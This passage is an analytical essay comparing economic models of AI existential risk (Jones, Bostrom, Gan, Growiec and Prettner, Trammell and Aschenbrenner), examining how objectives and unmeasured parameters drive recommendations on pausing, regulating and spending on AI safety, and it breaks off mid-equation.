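With γ = 2, the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 7.1 percent in exchange for infinite consumption, because utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. Utility in this case is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. If living standards would otherwise stay the same, the planner would accept a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth also moves people towards the ceiling, and with Jones's discounting it gives them an average utility of 6.5. This lowers the acceptable risk to 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1 percent. If γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction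 in exchange for infinite consumption.

This ceiling does not limit the gain from longer lives. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. That alone justifies an extinction risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, even if consumption never grows. It accounts for nearly all of the acceptable risk in the cases with γ of 2 or 3. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units".

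Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. If AI only raises consumption, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does, because a very long future is at stake and the gain from AI is limited. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises as the discount rate falls. In Jones's example, the effective discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, and the planner accepts a risk of about 91 percent.

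Under the survival objective in the earlier comparison, the distant future also matters, but the acceptable risk is less than 1 percent. Jones's planner accepts more risk because it counts person-years. With a fixed birth rate, a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner places enormous value on that growth. In Jones's version with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan is worth a risk of up to 50 percent. The example also assumes that without this AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. If medicine would eventually halve it anyway, the AI would only make that happen sooner, and a very patient planner would risk little for that.

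The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* changes how the planner values population size. If AI makes consumption infinite and halves the death rate, the acceptable risk under Jones's objective is 30 percent. It becomes 52 percent if AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, 36 percent if value rises only with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent with a more sharply curved function. The median of the published estimates of AI danger listed in the post is 25 percent. A planner who believed that figure would go ahead under the first three objectives and refuse under the last. The last result also depends on whether today's population is entered in the formula as 1 or as 8 billion.

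Houlden (2024), in an extension also titled *The AI Dilemma*, keeps the objective but gives the planner more realistic alternatives. If the economy can grow by 2 percent a year without AI, the best running time in a case close to log utility falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by 5 or 10 percent. The pause raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. With more curvature, the welfare lost to delayed growth exceeds the welfare gained from lower risk.

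In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code behind his original table of the best pause lengths had found local optima rather than global ones, and that with the corrected code, pausing is optimal in some cases where the table had no pause. The same error can occur in the example of the two lines of safety research.

### Finding an objective for a given answer

The inverse problem is to determine whether every course of action is optimal for some objective. If so, an author could reach any recommendation by choosing the right objective, and a proof of optimality would be worth little. Mathematicians have studied this problem in several settings, and the answer depends on which objectives they allow.

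In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman asked when a feedback rule is optimal for some cost. He considered a linear system with constant coefficients and one control, a rule that sets the control to a fixed weighted sum of the measured state variables, and a quadratic cost summed over an infinite horizon. As *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) recounts, Kalman showed that some rules stabilize the system without being optimal for any meaningful cost of this kind. A stabilizing rule is optimal for such a cost if and only if its "return difference" is at least one in absolute value at every frequency, which means the feedback never amplifies an oscillating disturbance.

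A small example shows how this works. Let x be the distance from a target, and suppose that x drifts away from zero at a rate equal to its own size unless a control u pushes it back:

dx/dt = x + u

The rule u = −kx returns x to the target for any k above 1. Suppose the cost at each moment is q x² + u², which penalizes being off target and pushing hard. The best rule then satisfies q = k(k − 2). For k = 3, q is 3, so the rule is optimal if the cost weights x² three times as heavily as u². For k = 1.5, q would have to be −0.75, which rewards being off target, so this rule is not optimal for any sensible cost of this form, even though it returns x to the target.

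The rule becomes optimal if the cost is (dx/dt)² + x²/4, which penalizes fast movement instead of hard pushing. In terms of x and u, this cost includes a product term xu, which Kalman's class of costs excludes. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that if the quadratic cost may include such products, every linear feedback rule that stabilizes a discrete-time linear system is optimal for some cost that is positive whenever the state or the control is nonzero. So whether "any stable rule is optimal" is true depends on whether the cost may include product terms.

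*On the Indeterminacy of Capital Accumulation Paths* (1986), by the economists Michele Boldrin and Luigi Montrucchio, models an economy that starts each period with capital x, chooses its next level of capital y, and receives a benefit V(x, y). The economy discounts future benefits by a factor δ per period. The paper proves that any rule y = θ(x) is the optimal policy for some strictly concave V and some sufficiently small δ, provided that θ maps a closed, bounded and convex set of capital levels into itself and has continuous second derivatives.

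The proof builds the objective from the answer. With one kind of capital, choose a large number A and define

U(x, y) = −y²/2 + y θ(x) − A x²/2

For each x, U(x, y) reaches its maximum, M(x), at y = θ(x). Let the benefit be V(x, y) = U(x, y) − δM(y). In the discrete-time version of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the planner maximizes V(x, y) + δM(y), which equals U(x, y). The planner therefore chooses θ(x), and M is the value function. V must still be made concave, which requires a large A and a small δ.

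For example, the rule θ(x) = 4x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1 produces chaotic swings in capital. With A = 50 and a discount factor of δ = 0.01, V is strictly concave, so these swings are the optimal plan. But each period then matters only a hundredth as much as the one before, so at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a period would have to last about a century and a half. Other choices of V allow somewhat more patience, but only up to a limit. Tapan Mitra, and independently Kazuo Nishimura and Makoto Yano, proved in 1996 that an optimal path in a model of this kind can repeat every three periods only if the discount factor is below about 0.38, and the chaotic rule includes such a cycle. The theorem therefore does not show that every kind of growth can be optimal for a patient planner.

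Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found a related ambiguity in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which is about inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. They assume finitely many states and actions, known probabilities of moving between states, a known discount factor below 1 and a reward that depends only on the state. They then derive linear inequalities that a reward must satisfy for a given policy to be optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every policy optimal, and usually many other rewards do too. Suppose a robot can move freely between a charging station and a corridor and always goes to the station. A reward fits this behavior only if it is at least as high at the station as in the corridor. We can therefore infer that the robot doesn't prefer the corridor, but not whether it prefers the station or by how much.

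Similarly, in the launch model, every launch date is optimal for some background hazard h. For instance, a ten-year delay maximizes humanity's chance of survival if h is about 0.8 percent a year. An author who is free to choose the objective can therefore make any launch date optimal, but not every policy, because no objective in the earlier table would have the planner launch while the risk is high and wait once it is low.

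### Future people, preferences and consent

Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's choice of objective. He finds the focus on people alive today uncharacteristic, since Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish the view that the vast number of possible future people should weigh heavily in present decisions. He also objects that the model counts well-being and ignores most of what people want. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others. He says grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and concludes that these preferences roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that this covers only people who already exist, and that he cares about future generations too.

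He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. This is a plausible guess, but he cites no survey. He is also right that launching can be optimal in the model at a risk as high as 95 percent. But a planner who counts plain life-years would launch immediately at that risk only if safety research removed less than about 0.06 percent of the remaining risk each year.

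Haggstrom's last objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step, though requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. In a control problem, consent would be a constraint rather than part of the objective, because it limits what the planner may do however large the benefits are.

Averages also hide how much people's interests differ. Suppose the risk in Bostrom's formula starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and each person's death rate is constant. Someone who expects to live ten more years would gain from an immediate launch, even if the risk were as high as 48 percent. Someone who expects to live 60 more years should want to wait four years, until the risk is 13 percent. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would bring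 the best launch date forward, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

Bostrom also published the paper on the forum LessWrong, where some readers raised the possibility of fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. The model gives a failed launch a value of zero. If failure were as bad as success is good, the acceptable risk would halve to 9.3 percent, and the best delay in the 20 percent case would rise from eight months to a little over seven years.

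Bostrom's defense is that he never presents the objective as the right one. He limits the paper to "Existing People" in its subtitle, says in the opening pages that he is leaving the perspective of future generations for later, and denies in the conclusion that the analysis supports any particular policy. In his replies to readers, he writes that he would not endorse the standpoint all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", in which rival ethical theories bargain over a decision. He argues that if ethics is complicated, it helps to examine one element at a time.

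That is a normal way to do philosophy, but Haggstrom calls the disclaimer a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which question to publish first. When asked whether people would quote the paper that way, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

The disclaimer covers the numbers, which follow from stated assumptions, but some of Bostrom's broader statements leave the assumptions out. He concludes that the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence is surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The analogy fits individuals, who die at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year in his model. If the patient is humanity and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, it can expect to live another thousand years, so there is much less reason to hurry.

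With Bostrom's first objective, the best delay is zero, nine years or several decades, depending on the risk and the pace of safety research. A commenter in the same discussion therefore went too far in writing that the choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer". For a given pace of research, the objective determines how much risk is acceptable.

### Arguing for an objective

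A modeler can reply that the choice of objective need not be arbitrary, because there may be good reasons for it unrelated to AI. Some parts of an objective do have such support. Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy and that further years add little, which would make the best launch date much later. He argues against it by citing a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is independent evidence because it was not designed with superintelligence in mind, but it is about a few extra months and is little evidence of how people would value their thousandth year.

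Jones also uses data to set the value of a year of life and, in part, the curvature of utility, γ. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* puts the measured value of γ at around 1.5. In Jones's simpler model, with growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, that value implies running the AI for eight years at a total risk of about 8 percent. Log utility gives a total risk of 33 percent, so the evidence narrows the range considerably. However, economists infer such values largely from choices about ordinary incomes and small risks, and extending them to infinite consumption or the death of everyone is a further assumption. Jones notes that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people would consider extinction worse.

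Philosophers disagree about whether the planner should count people who do not exist yet, and the question cannot be settled with data. In the launch model, the delay is eight months under one choice and 29 years under the other.

Authors sometimes judge an objective by its results. Jones sets aside values of γ at or below 1 partly because they would justify almost any risk for infinite consumption, which he calls "unappealing". He adds that much of the economics literature also favors values above 1. Judging an objective this way is reasonable in ethics, where people often give up a principle because it has an intolerable consequence. But the theorem then serves as a test of the objective, so if an author rejects objectives because they justify too much risk, the finding that the remaining ones imply caution is not independent evidence for it.

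### Results that do not depend on the objective

A more modest approach is to report only conclusions that hold under every defensible objective. In the launch model with a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, waiting improves both life expectancy and long-run survival for the first eight months, and worsens both after 29 years (if the background hazard is 0.1 percent). A planner who values any mixture of the two should therefore launch between those times. This range excludes very little, and even its lower limit disappears if life after the launch is twice as good and the planner discounts at 3 percent, because launching at once is then best.

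The objectives agree more when the risk is higher. If the risk starts at 50 percent and again falls by 10 percent a year, waiting is optimal under every objective in the earlier table. It is also optimal under Bostrom's objective with a discount rate of up to 3 percent, however good life after the launch might be. The shortest of all these waits is about three and a half years. If safety research removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, the objectives no longer agree, and the optimal delay ranges from zero to about 390 years (for survival with a background hazard of 0.01 percent).

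Bostrom's advice to pause while safety research on the finished system is progressing quickly does not depend on ignoring future people. The acceptable risk is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r) for a planner who counts life-years and h/(h + r) for one who cares about survival, and both fall as safety research speeds up. The length of the pause, however, does depend on the objective. In his four-stage scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, his own objective gives a pause of 1.3 years. The survival objective gives about 78 years if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and 6.3 years if it is 1 percent.

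This leaves open who decides which objectives are defensible. If log utility counts as defensible, the planner in Jones's model accepts any risk below 100 percent in exchange for infinite consumption. Otherwise, the limit may be 7 percent or lower.

Modelers can avoid drawing that line by reporting break-even values for the objective. Suppose a planner adds the life-years of people now alive to a separate value for humanity's long-run survival, and assume the 20 percent starting risk and a background hazard of 0.1 percent. If survival is worth 950 years of life for a population of today's size, the best delay is five years. If it is worth 2,600 years, the best delay is ten years, and the risk at launch is 7 percent. For a twenty-year delay to be best, survival must be worth about 11,500 years.

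## Parameters that nobody has measured

Two modelers who agree on an objective can still reach opposite recommendations if they use different parameter values, and those values vary widely in quality. Some are *estimates* inferred from observations, such as Bostrom's death rate for a healthy 20-year-old, which readers can check against mortality records. Others are *fitted to a judgment*, meaning that the modeler adjusts a parameter until the model reproduces an expert's opinion about some outcome, such as the overall chance of catastrophe. The rest are *illustrative* values that the author picks because an example needs them, as Jones did with the yearly extinction risks in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

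If all the parameters that matter to the answer are estimated from data, a model can predict outcomes in the world with a margin of error, provided the future is enough like the period the data come from. A parameter fitted to a judgment supports only the conditional claim that anyone who accepts the judgment and the equations should accept what follows from them. That can be useful, because people often don't notice what their opinions imply, but it adds no evidence for the opinion. A model with illustrative parameters can show how a mechanism works, but the size of the result means little. Economists call all three approaches calibration, so a reader who sees only the results can't tell which kind of parameter produced them.

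### Two promises and an unknown

Gan's model is a good test case because the paper gives the source of each parameter. In the model, a regulator wants to promise that the hazard rate from a leading AI laboratory will stay within a ceiling. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than a year later than it would at full speed, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. The regulator must commit to a rule before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

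Capability F runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The laboratory has computing power K and gives a share x to capability research, a share s to safety research and the rest to customers. The equations are

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

dS/dt = a σ y(s)

In the first equation, quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles its speed. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1, because better AI systems do faster research. In the second, σ is the safety knowledge that the laboratory gains per month when it gives safety research its usual 5 percent of computing power, and y(s) is a multiplier for other shares:

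y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 √(s/0.05)

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. The largest unknown is a, the productivity of safety research. It equals 1 if safety research produces as much knowledge as the calibration implies and 0.5 if it produces half as much. As in the earlier formula, safety knowledge S multiplies both the state hazard h and the step hazard k by exp(−S).

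The tenfold speed-up, the exponent of 0.5, both halves in y(s) and the laboratory's usual division of computing power (50 percent for capability research, 5 for safety, 45 for customers) are all illustrative. Gan also classes the growth of computing power, which doubles every six months in the model, as illustrative. Gan cites evidence that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about that often since the early 2010s, but the parameter in the model is the growth of one laboratory's total supply during a future period of very fast progress.

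### From an example to a calibration

The fitted parameters are based on the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026. In it, imaginary risk assessors conclude that going from F = 0 to F = 1 at full speed would take 1.5 years and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They also conclude that a "safety case regime", in which the government caps the risk each company may run, could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The organization separately estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. It says it is "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and gives the assessors' numbers "for the sake of example".

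Gan sets the speed of research so that the full-speed path takes 18 months. A 75 percent probability then fixes the cumulative hazard along that path at ln 4, or 1.386. To spread this over the 18 months, Gan assumes that the hazard per unit of capability grows ninefold from start to finish, and that state and step hazard contribute equally. Even at full speed, the laboratory learns something about safety, which lowers the hazard, so Gan removes this effect to find how dangerous each model would be without it. The final model's state hazard, h(1), is 2.82 per month.

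The 40 percent determines how productive safety research is. It corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the very start, with the usual 5 percent share for safety research and no growth in computing power, after which the laboratory follows the full-speed path. The knowledge from the pause multiplies all later hazard by exp(−12σ), and running the initial model for those 12 months adds a hazard of 0.018, so

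1.386 exp(−12σ) + 0.018 = 0.511

The solution is σ = 0.086, which means that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

This is a lot to infer from one example. In the regime that the AI Futures Project describes, which is not a pause, companies would also withdraw models that they caught misbehaving, choose safer designs and monitor their systems more closely. The organization thinks extra time is worth most near the end of the takeoff. In Gan's equation, the whole improvement comes from a year of research at the beginning, which the paper acknowledges is a modeling assumption. The result is also sensitive to the imaginary assessors' judgment. The same method would give 5.8 percent of hazard removed per month if they had settled on 50 percent instead of 40, and 11 percent if they had settled on 30.

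### The minimum learning time

Gan's central result is an inequality, and its derivation takes only a few lines. Just before the end of the takeoff, the hazard is at least the final model's state hazard after protection, h(1) exp(−S). To keep this under a ceiling c, the laboratory needs

S ≥ ln[ h(1)/c ]

Safety knowledge starts at zero. It can never grow faster than a σ y(1) a month, the rate when all computing power goes into safety research, so after T months it is at most a σ y(1) T. The takeoff must therefore last at least

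T ≥ ln[ h(1)/c ] / ( a σ y(1) )

Slowing down or rearranging the research cannot get around this, because the laboratory has to produce the knowledge and cannot produce it any faster.

In the scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The final model's state hazard is 57 times as high, so the laboratory needs ln 57, or 4.05, units of safety knowledge to bring it down to the ceiling. At the fitted productivity, it can learn at most 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 units a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for the full-speed path plus 12 of delay.

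The minimum time is inversely proportional to productivity, a, so it is 30 months or less only if a is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57. This means that a month of ordinary safety research has to remove at least 4.8 percent of later hazard. A regulator who cannot rule out a lower productivity cannot guarantee that both promises will be kept under any rule.

The inequality also shows how far either promise must be relaxed. At half the fitted productivity, the minimum learning time is 34.4 months, so the regulator would have to either allow at least 16.4 months of delay or raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month.

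### Learning first and then repeating the path

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough, because a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research for 30 months would not advance in capability. Gan therefore looks for a policy that keeps both promises. For the first 12 months, the laboratory does only safety research and capability stands still. It then repeats the full-speed path one year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the capability research that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth. The rest goes into safety research, and customers get nothing until the takeoff ends in month 30.

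This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level the first year yields 1.96 units of knowledge and the next 18 months yield 2.78, for a total of 4.74. The laboratory needs more than the 4.05 units in the inequality because it is still advancing at full pace when it reaches the final level. The step hazard there is as large as the state hazard, so the laboratory has to halve the total hazard once more. Gan leaves open whether some other policy could keep both promises at a productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

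At 0.69 the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent assumes the fitted productivity of safety research, and it would be higher if that research were less productive. The policy gives up 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. That figure depends heavily on the horizon, because customers lose all of that value in the first two years. However, the first five years at full speed are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two, because services become more valuable as AI improves and computing power grows.

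Better evidence would reduce the loss from the guarantee. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the laboratory could learn for 7.5 months instead of 12 and keep serving some customers afterwards. The loss over five years would then be 4.1 percent.

### What survives a change of numbers

The inequality holds for any positive parameter values, as long as the ceiling is below the final model's unprotected hazard. Errors in the productivity of safety research matter more than errors in the danger of the final model, because only the danger enters through a logarithm. If the final model is twice as dangerous as Gan assumes, the minimum learning time rises from 17.2 to 20.1 months. If safety research is half as productive, the time doubles.

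The numerical bounds are much less stable. The first two rows of the next table are Gan's results, and the others come from putting different numbers into the same equations. Each bound is a fraction of the productivity fitted in that row.

| Change to the scenario | No rule works below | Learning first works above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, not 18 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
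| Safety-case regime leaves a 50% risk, not 40% | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Safety-case regime leaves a 30% risk | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Ceiling of 1% a month per company, not 1.6% | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Full-speed risk of 10%, same ceiling and safety yield | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The last row seems to contradict Gan, who reports that the bounds stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent. The results differ because Gan sets the ceiling so that a laboratory that slows down just enough to obey it uses up exactly the year of permitted delay. A lower risk then lowers the ceiling proportionally, and the ratio h(1)/c doesn't change. If a regulator has already decided how much hazard is tolerable, the ceiling stays fixed, and a lower risk makes the promises much easier to keep. This matters because 75 percent is high. Gan notes that the group Samotsvety Forecasting put the risk of a takeover by misaligned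 AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent.

The share of services that customers lose changes even more. With a 36-month takeoff, they lose 43 percent of five-year services under the policy of learning first, instead of 13 percent, because they now wait until month 48. The remaining risk falls only slightly, from 8 to 7 percent.

Sometimes even the direction of an effect depends on which judgment the modeler keeps. Suppose safety research is half as productive as the calibration implies, and the laboratory obeys the ceiling by slowing down for as long as necessary. The modeler can keep either the models' original hazards or the original 75 percent risk at full speed, and no data favor one choice over the other. With the original hazards, the risk at full speed rises to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling reduces it to 88.1 percent. If the modeler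 instead scales the hazards down until the risk at full speed is again 75 percent, the same ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 points, because the laboratory spends so many extra months under a lower hazard.

Gan rightly says that the magnitudes are "judgments, not estimates" and that the analytical results do not depend on them. However, the abstract gives the 8 percent and 13 percent figures with only the words "in a calibrated scenario" as a warning, and those are the numbers people are likely to repeat.

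### How much to spend on safety

The productivity of safety work is also the weak point of a model that sets out to answer a different question. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers a society that faces a single extinction risk at the end of a period of T years and can spend part of its income on reducing it. If total spending is x, the risk is

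δ(x) = (1 − φ) δ0 + φ δ0 exp(−αx)

Here δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend balances the consumption people give up now against the value of the lives they expect to save.

In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones values the remaining life of an average American at 180 years of consumption, dividing the 10 million dollars that US agencies use as the value of a life by average annual consumption of 56,000 dollars. Of these parameters, only the value of life is based on measurements of how people behave. The 1 percent is a judgment, and a cautious one compared with the survey medians of 5 to 10 percent. No data support the two numbers for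 the effectiveness of spending.

The best plan in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He then changes the inputs one at a time.

| Input changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% / 2% | 8.3 / 23.2 |
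| Money can remove 20% / 80% of the risk | 5.9 / 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% / 80% of the removable part | 7.2 / 12.5 |
| Life worth 5 million / 15 million dollars | 8.3 / 20.2 |
| Risk arrives after 5 / 20 years | 16.9 / 10.2 |

Every entry is above 5 percent, but the entries come from changing one input at a time and leaving all the others at favorable values, so they can overstate how robust the case for heavy spending is. Adding a future generation as large as today's population to the objective raises the main figure to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran ten million simulations that drew all five inputs at random from wide ranges. The best amount was zero in 33.1 percent of them and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent, and the average was 8.1 percent.

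The 65.1 percent is the share of parameter combinations in which such spending is worthwhile, within ranges that Jones chose and with every value in a range equally likely. It is not the probability that the spending is worthwhile, because it depends on his choice of ranges. When he raises the upper limit on extinction risk from 2 percent to 10 percent, the share rises to 86.5 percent without any new evidence about AI.

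Optimal spending also drops sharply when effectiveness is low. It is 7.2 percent of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, but zero if it would remove less than about 15 percent. Jones's claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP "can be justified" in most of his cases is fair, but the higher estimates, such as 15.8 percent, depend on a value for effectiveness that is as much a guess as Gan's value for productivity.

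### Tolerable risk and a hidden parameter

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much extinction risk a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it.) In their model, consumption grows 1.75 percent a year forever if AI does not take over. If AI does take over, consumption might grow 30 percent a year, unless the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once.

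With a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 percent if γ, the curvature of utility, is 1, but only 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent if γ is 2. (The paper's text gives 0.0028 percent for γ = 1.5, but the 0.0028 in its table is a probability, which equals 0.28 percent.) The growth rate matters far less. With γ = 1.5, increasing growth from 5 to 40 percent a year raises the acceptable risk only from 0.11 to 0.30 percent.

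Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1, in line with most estimates. They conclude that a planner would tolerate almost no risk and describe their results as robust to a wide variety of parameter choices. However, one number stays the same in all these comparisons. Their utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

and it equals zero, the value of being dead, when C is 1. They interpret this as the minimum that a person needs to survive. The value of C today is therefore the number of times that people's consumption exceeds the minimum.

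Solving the formulas backwards from the published results gives a C of about 47,000 for all three curvatures. That looks like yearly consumption in dollars in a rich country, which would put the survival minimum at one dollar a year. With γ = 2, this C makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in the estimates that Jones uses in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

The following table uses the same growth rates and 3 percent discount rate but changes this one number. The third column uses a survival minimum of 1,000 dollars a year, and the last uses a value of C that makes a year of life worth 6 years of consumption.

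| Curvature γ | Published | Minimum of 1,000 dollars | Year of life worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% | 7.8% |

With γ = 2, the acceptable risk rises from about one in 87,000 to one in 13. The figures in the last column are close to those in Jones's earlier paper, where the same curvature gives 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. A planner with this curvature would still turn down the gamble at many of the risks that experts quote. But the finding that almost no risk is tolerable comes mostly from the unit of consumption, which Growiec and Prettner never vary in their robustness checks.

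### Reading a model backwards

Given a value for every parameter, each of the three models produces a recommendation, such as 15.8 percent of GDP. Users can instead solve any of the models for a parameter's break-even value. They then need to know only whether the parameter is above or below that value, and people who disagree widely about the parameter may still agree about that.

In Jones's model, for example, the condition for spending nothing is

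α φ δ0 × (value of life after the T years) < 1

where the value of life is discounted and measured in years of today's consumption. With his main values, this holds only if the ten-year extinction risk is below about 0.24 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP is optimal if the risk is above about 0.26 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent can both accept that conclusion, although they would disagree about the best amount.

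Growiec and Prettner deliberately make no prediction of p(doom), because experts' guesses range from zero to almost 100 percent. They ask instead how much risk would be acceptable. They break p(doom) down into the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that it is misaligned, and that an aligned system later goes wrong and cannot be corrected. If all four are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent. For γ = 2, the recalculated threshold of 7.8 percent lies between survey medians of 5 and 10 percent, so the disagreement about p(doom) affects the decision. With log utility, the threshold is 59 percent, and both medians lead to the same decision.

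A break-even value for one parameter depends on all the others. Jones gets 0.24 percent by assuming that money can remove half of the risk and that a year's GDP would remove half of that. If both figures are 10 percent instead, the break-even risk rises to 7.8 percent, well above his main value of 1 percent. Anyone who quotes a break-even value should therefore say how much it changes when the other guesses change, and preferably give it for several combinations of them. Working backwards also doesn't protect against an error like the one-dollar minimum, which affects the break-even value itself.

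Gan's bound of 0.57 is a break-even value too. To use it, a regulator only has to know whether a month of ordinary research could plausibly remove less than 4.8 percent of later hazard, not exactly how productive safety research is. Nobody can yet rule that out, so the model doesn't show that the two promises are safe to make. It does identify the evidence that would settle the question, which Gan describes as measurements of how much safety research reduces hazard and how well the knowledge carries over to stronger models.

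## Assumptions built into the equations, and the step from model to world

A break-even value is useful when nobody knows a parameter, but calculating one means taking the equations as given. The form of an equation can matter more than any number in it, because it can determine whether slowing down raises or lowers risk, whatever the parameter values.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

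Take Gan's formula with its state hazard h(F) and step hazard k(F), leave out safety knowledge for now, and write Ḟ for dF/dt, the speed at which capability rises. The laboratory then spends 1/Ḟ months on each unit of capability, so one can add up the hazard level by level instead of month by month:

H = ∫ h(F)/Ḟ dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Only the first integral contains the speed, so slowing down could not help by itself in the earlier invented example. This is true no matter how small the state hazard is and how large the step hazard is.

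Speed drops out of the step integral because of one assumption, that step hazard per month is exactly proportional to speed. Suppose that it is k(F) Ḟ^ζ instead, where the exponent ζ (zeta) need not be 1. The step integral becomes

∫ k(F) Ḟ^(ζ−1) dF

If ζ is 2, halving the speed halves the step hazard. Assuming this value would be reasonable if, for example, a hurried laboratory had less time to examine each new model. If ζ is below 1, slowing down increases even the step hazard.

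The next table shows the probability of catastrophe when the ten-month advance in that example takes half or twice as long. In the example, state and step each contribute 0.1 to the cumulative hazard over the original ten months.

| Length of the advance | Step hazard proportional to speed | To speed squared | To speed cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 14% | 22% | 36% |
| 10 months | 18% | 18% | 18% |
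| 20 months | 26% | 22% | 20% |

All three equations give the same risk for an advance that takes ten months, so knowing that risk exactly would not help in choosing between them. But a laboratory now taking ten months should speed up if hazard is proportional to speed, keep its current pace if hazard rises with the square of speed, and slow down to about 12.6 months if hazard rises with the cube.

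### The case for faster progress

The best-known argument from this accounting is by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their opening model has only state hazard. The yearly chance δ of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare) depends on the level of technology A and on nothing else. The probability that humanity never suffers one is exp(−X), where

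X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

In this model, technology passes through every level once, and faster progress means less time at each. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and acceleration cannot make that worse. If X is finite, acceleration lowers X. So faster progress never raises the model's long-run risk, even when it makes the next few years more dangerous. But a permanent halt makes catastrophe certain, because humanity then faces the same positive hazard forever.

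X is finite only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner need a reason to expect that. In their next model, a planner can buy safety by giving up consumption:

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

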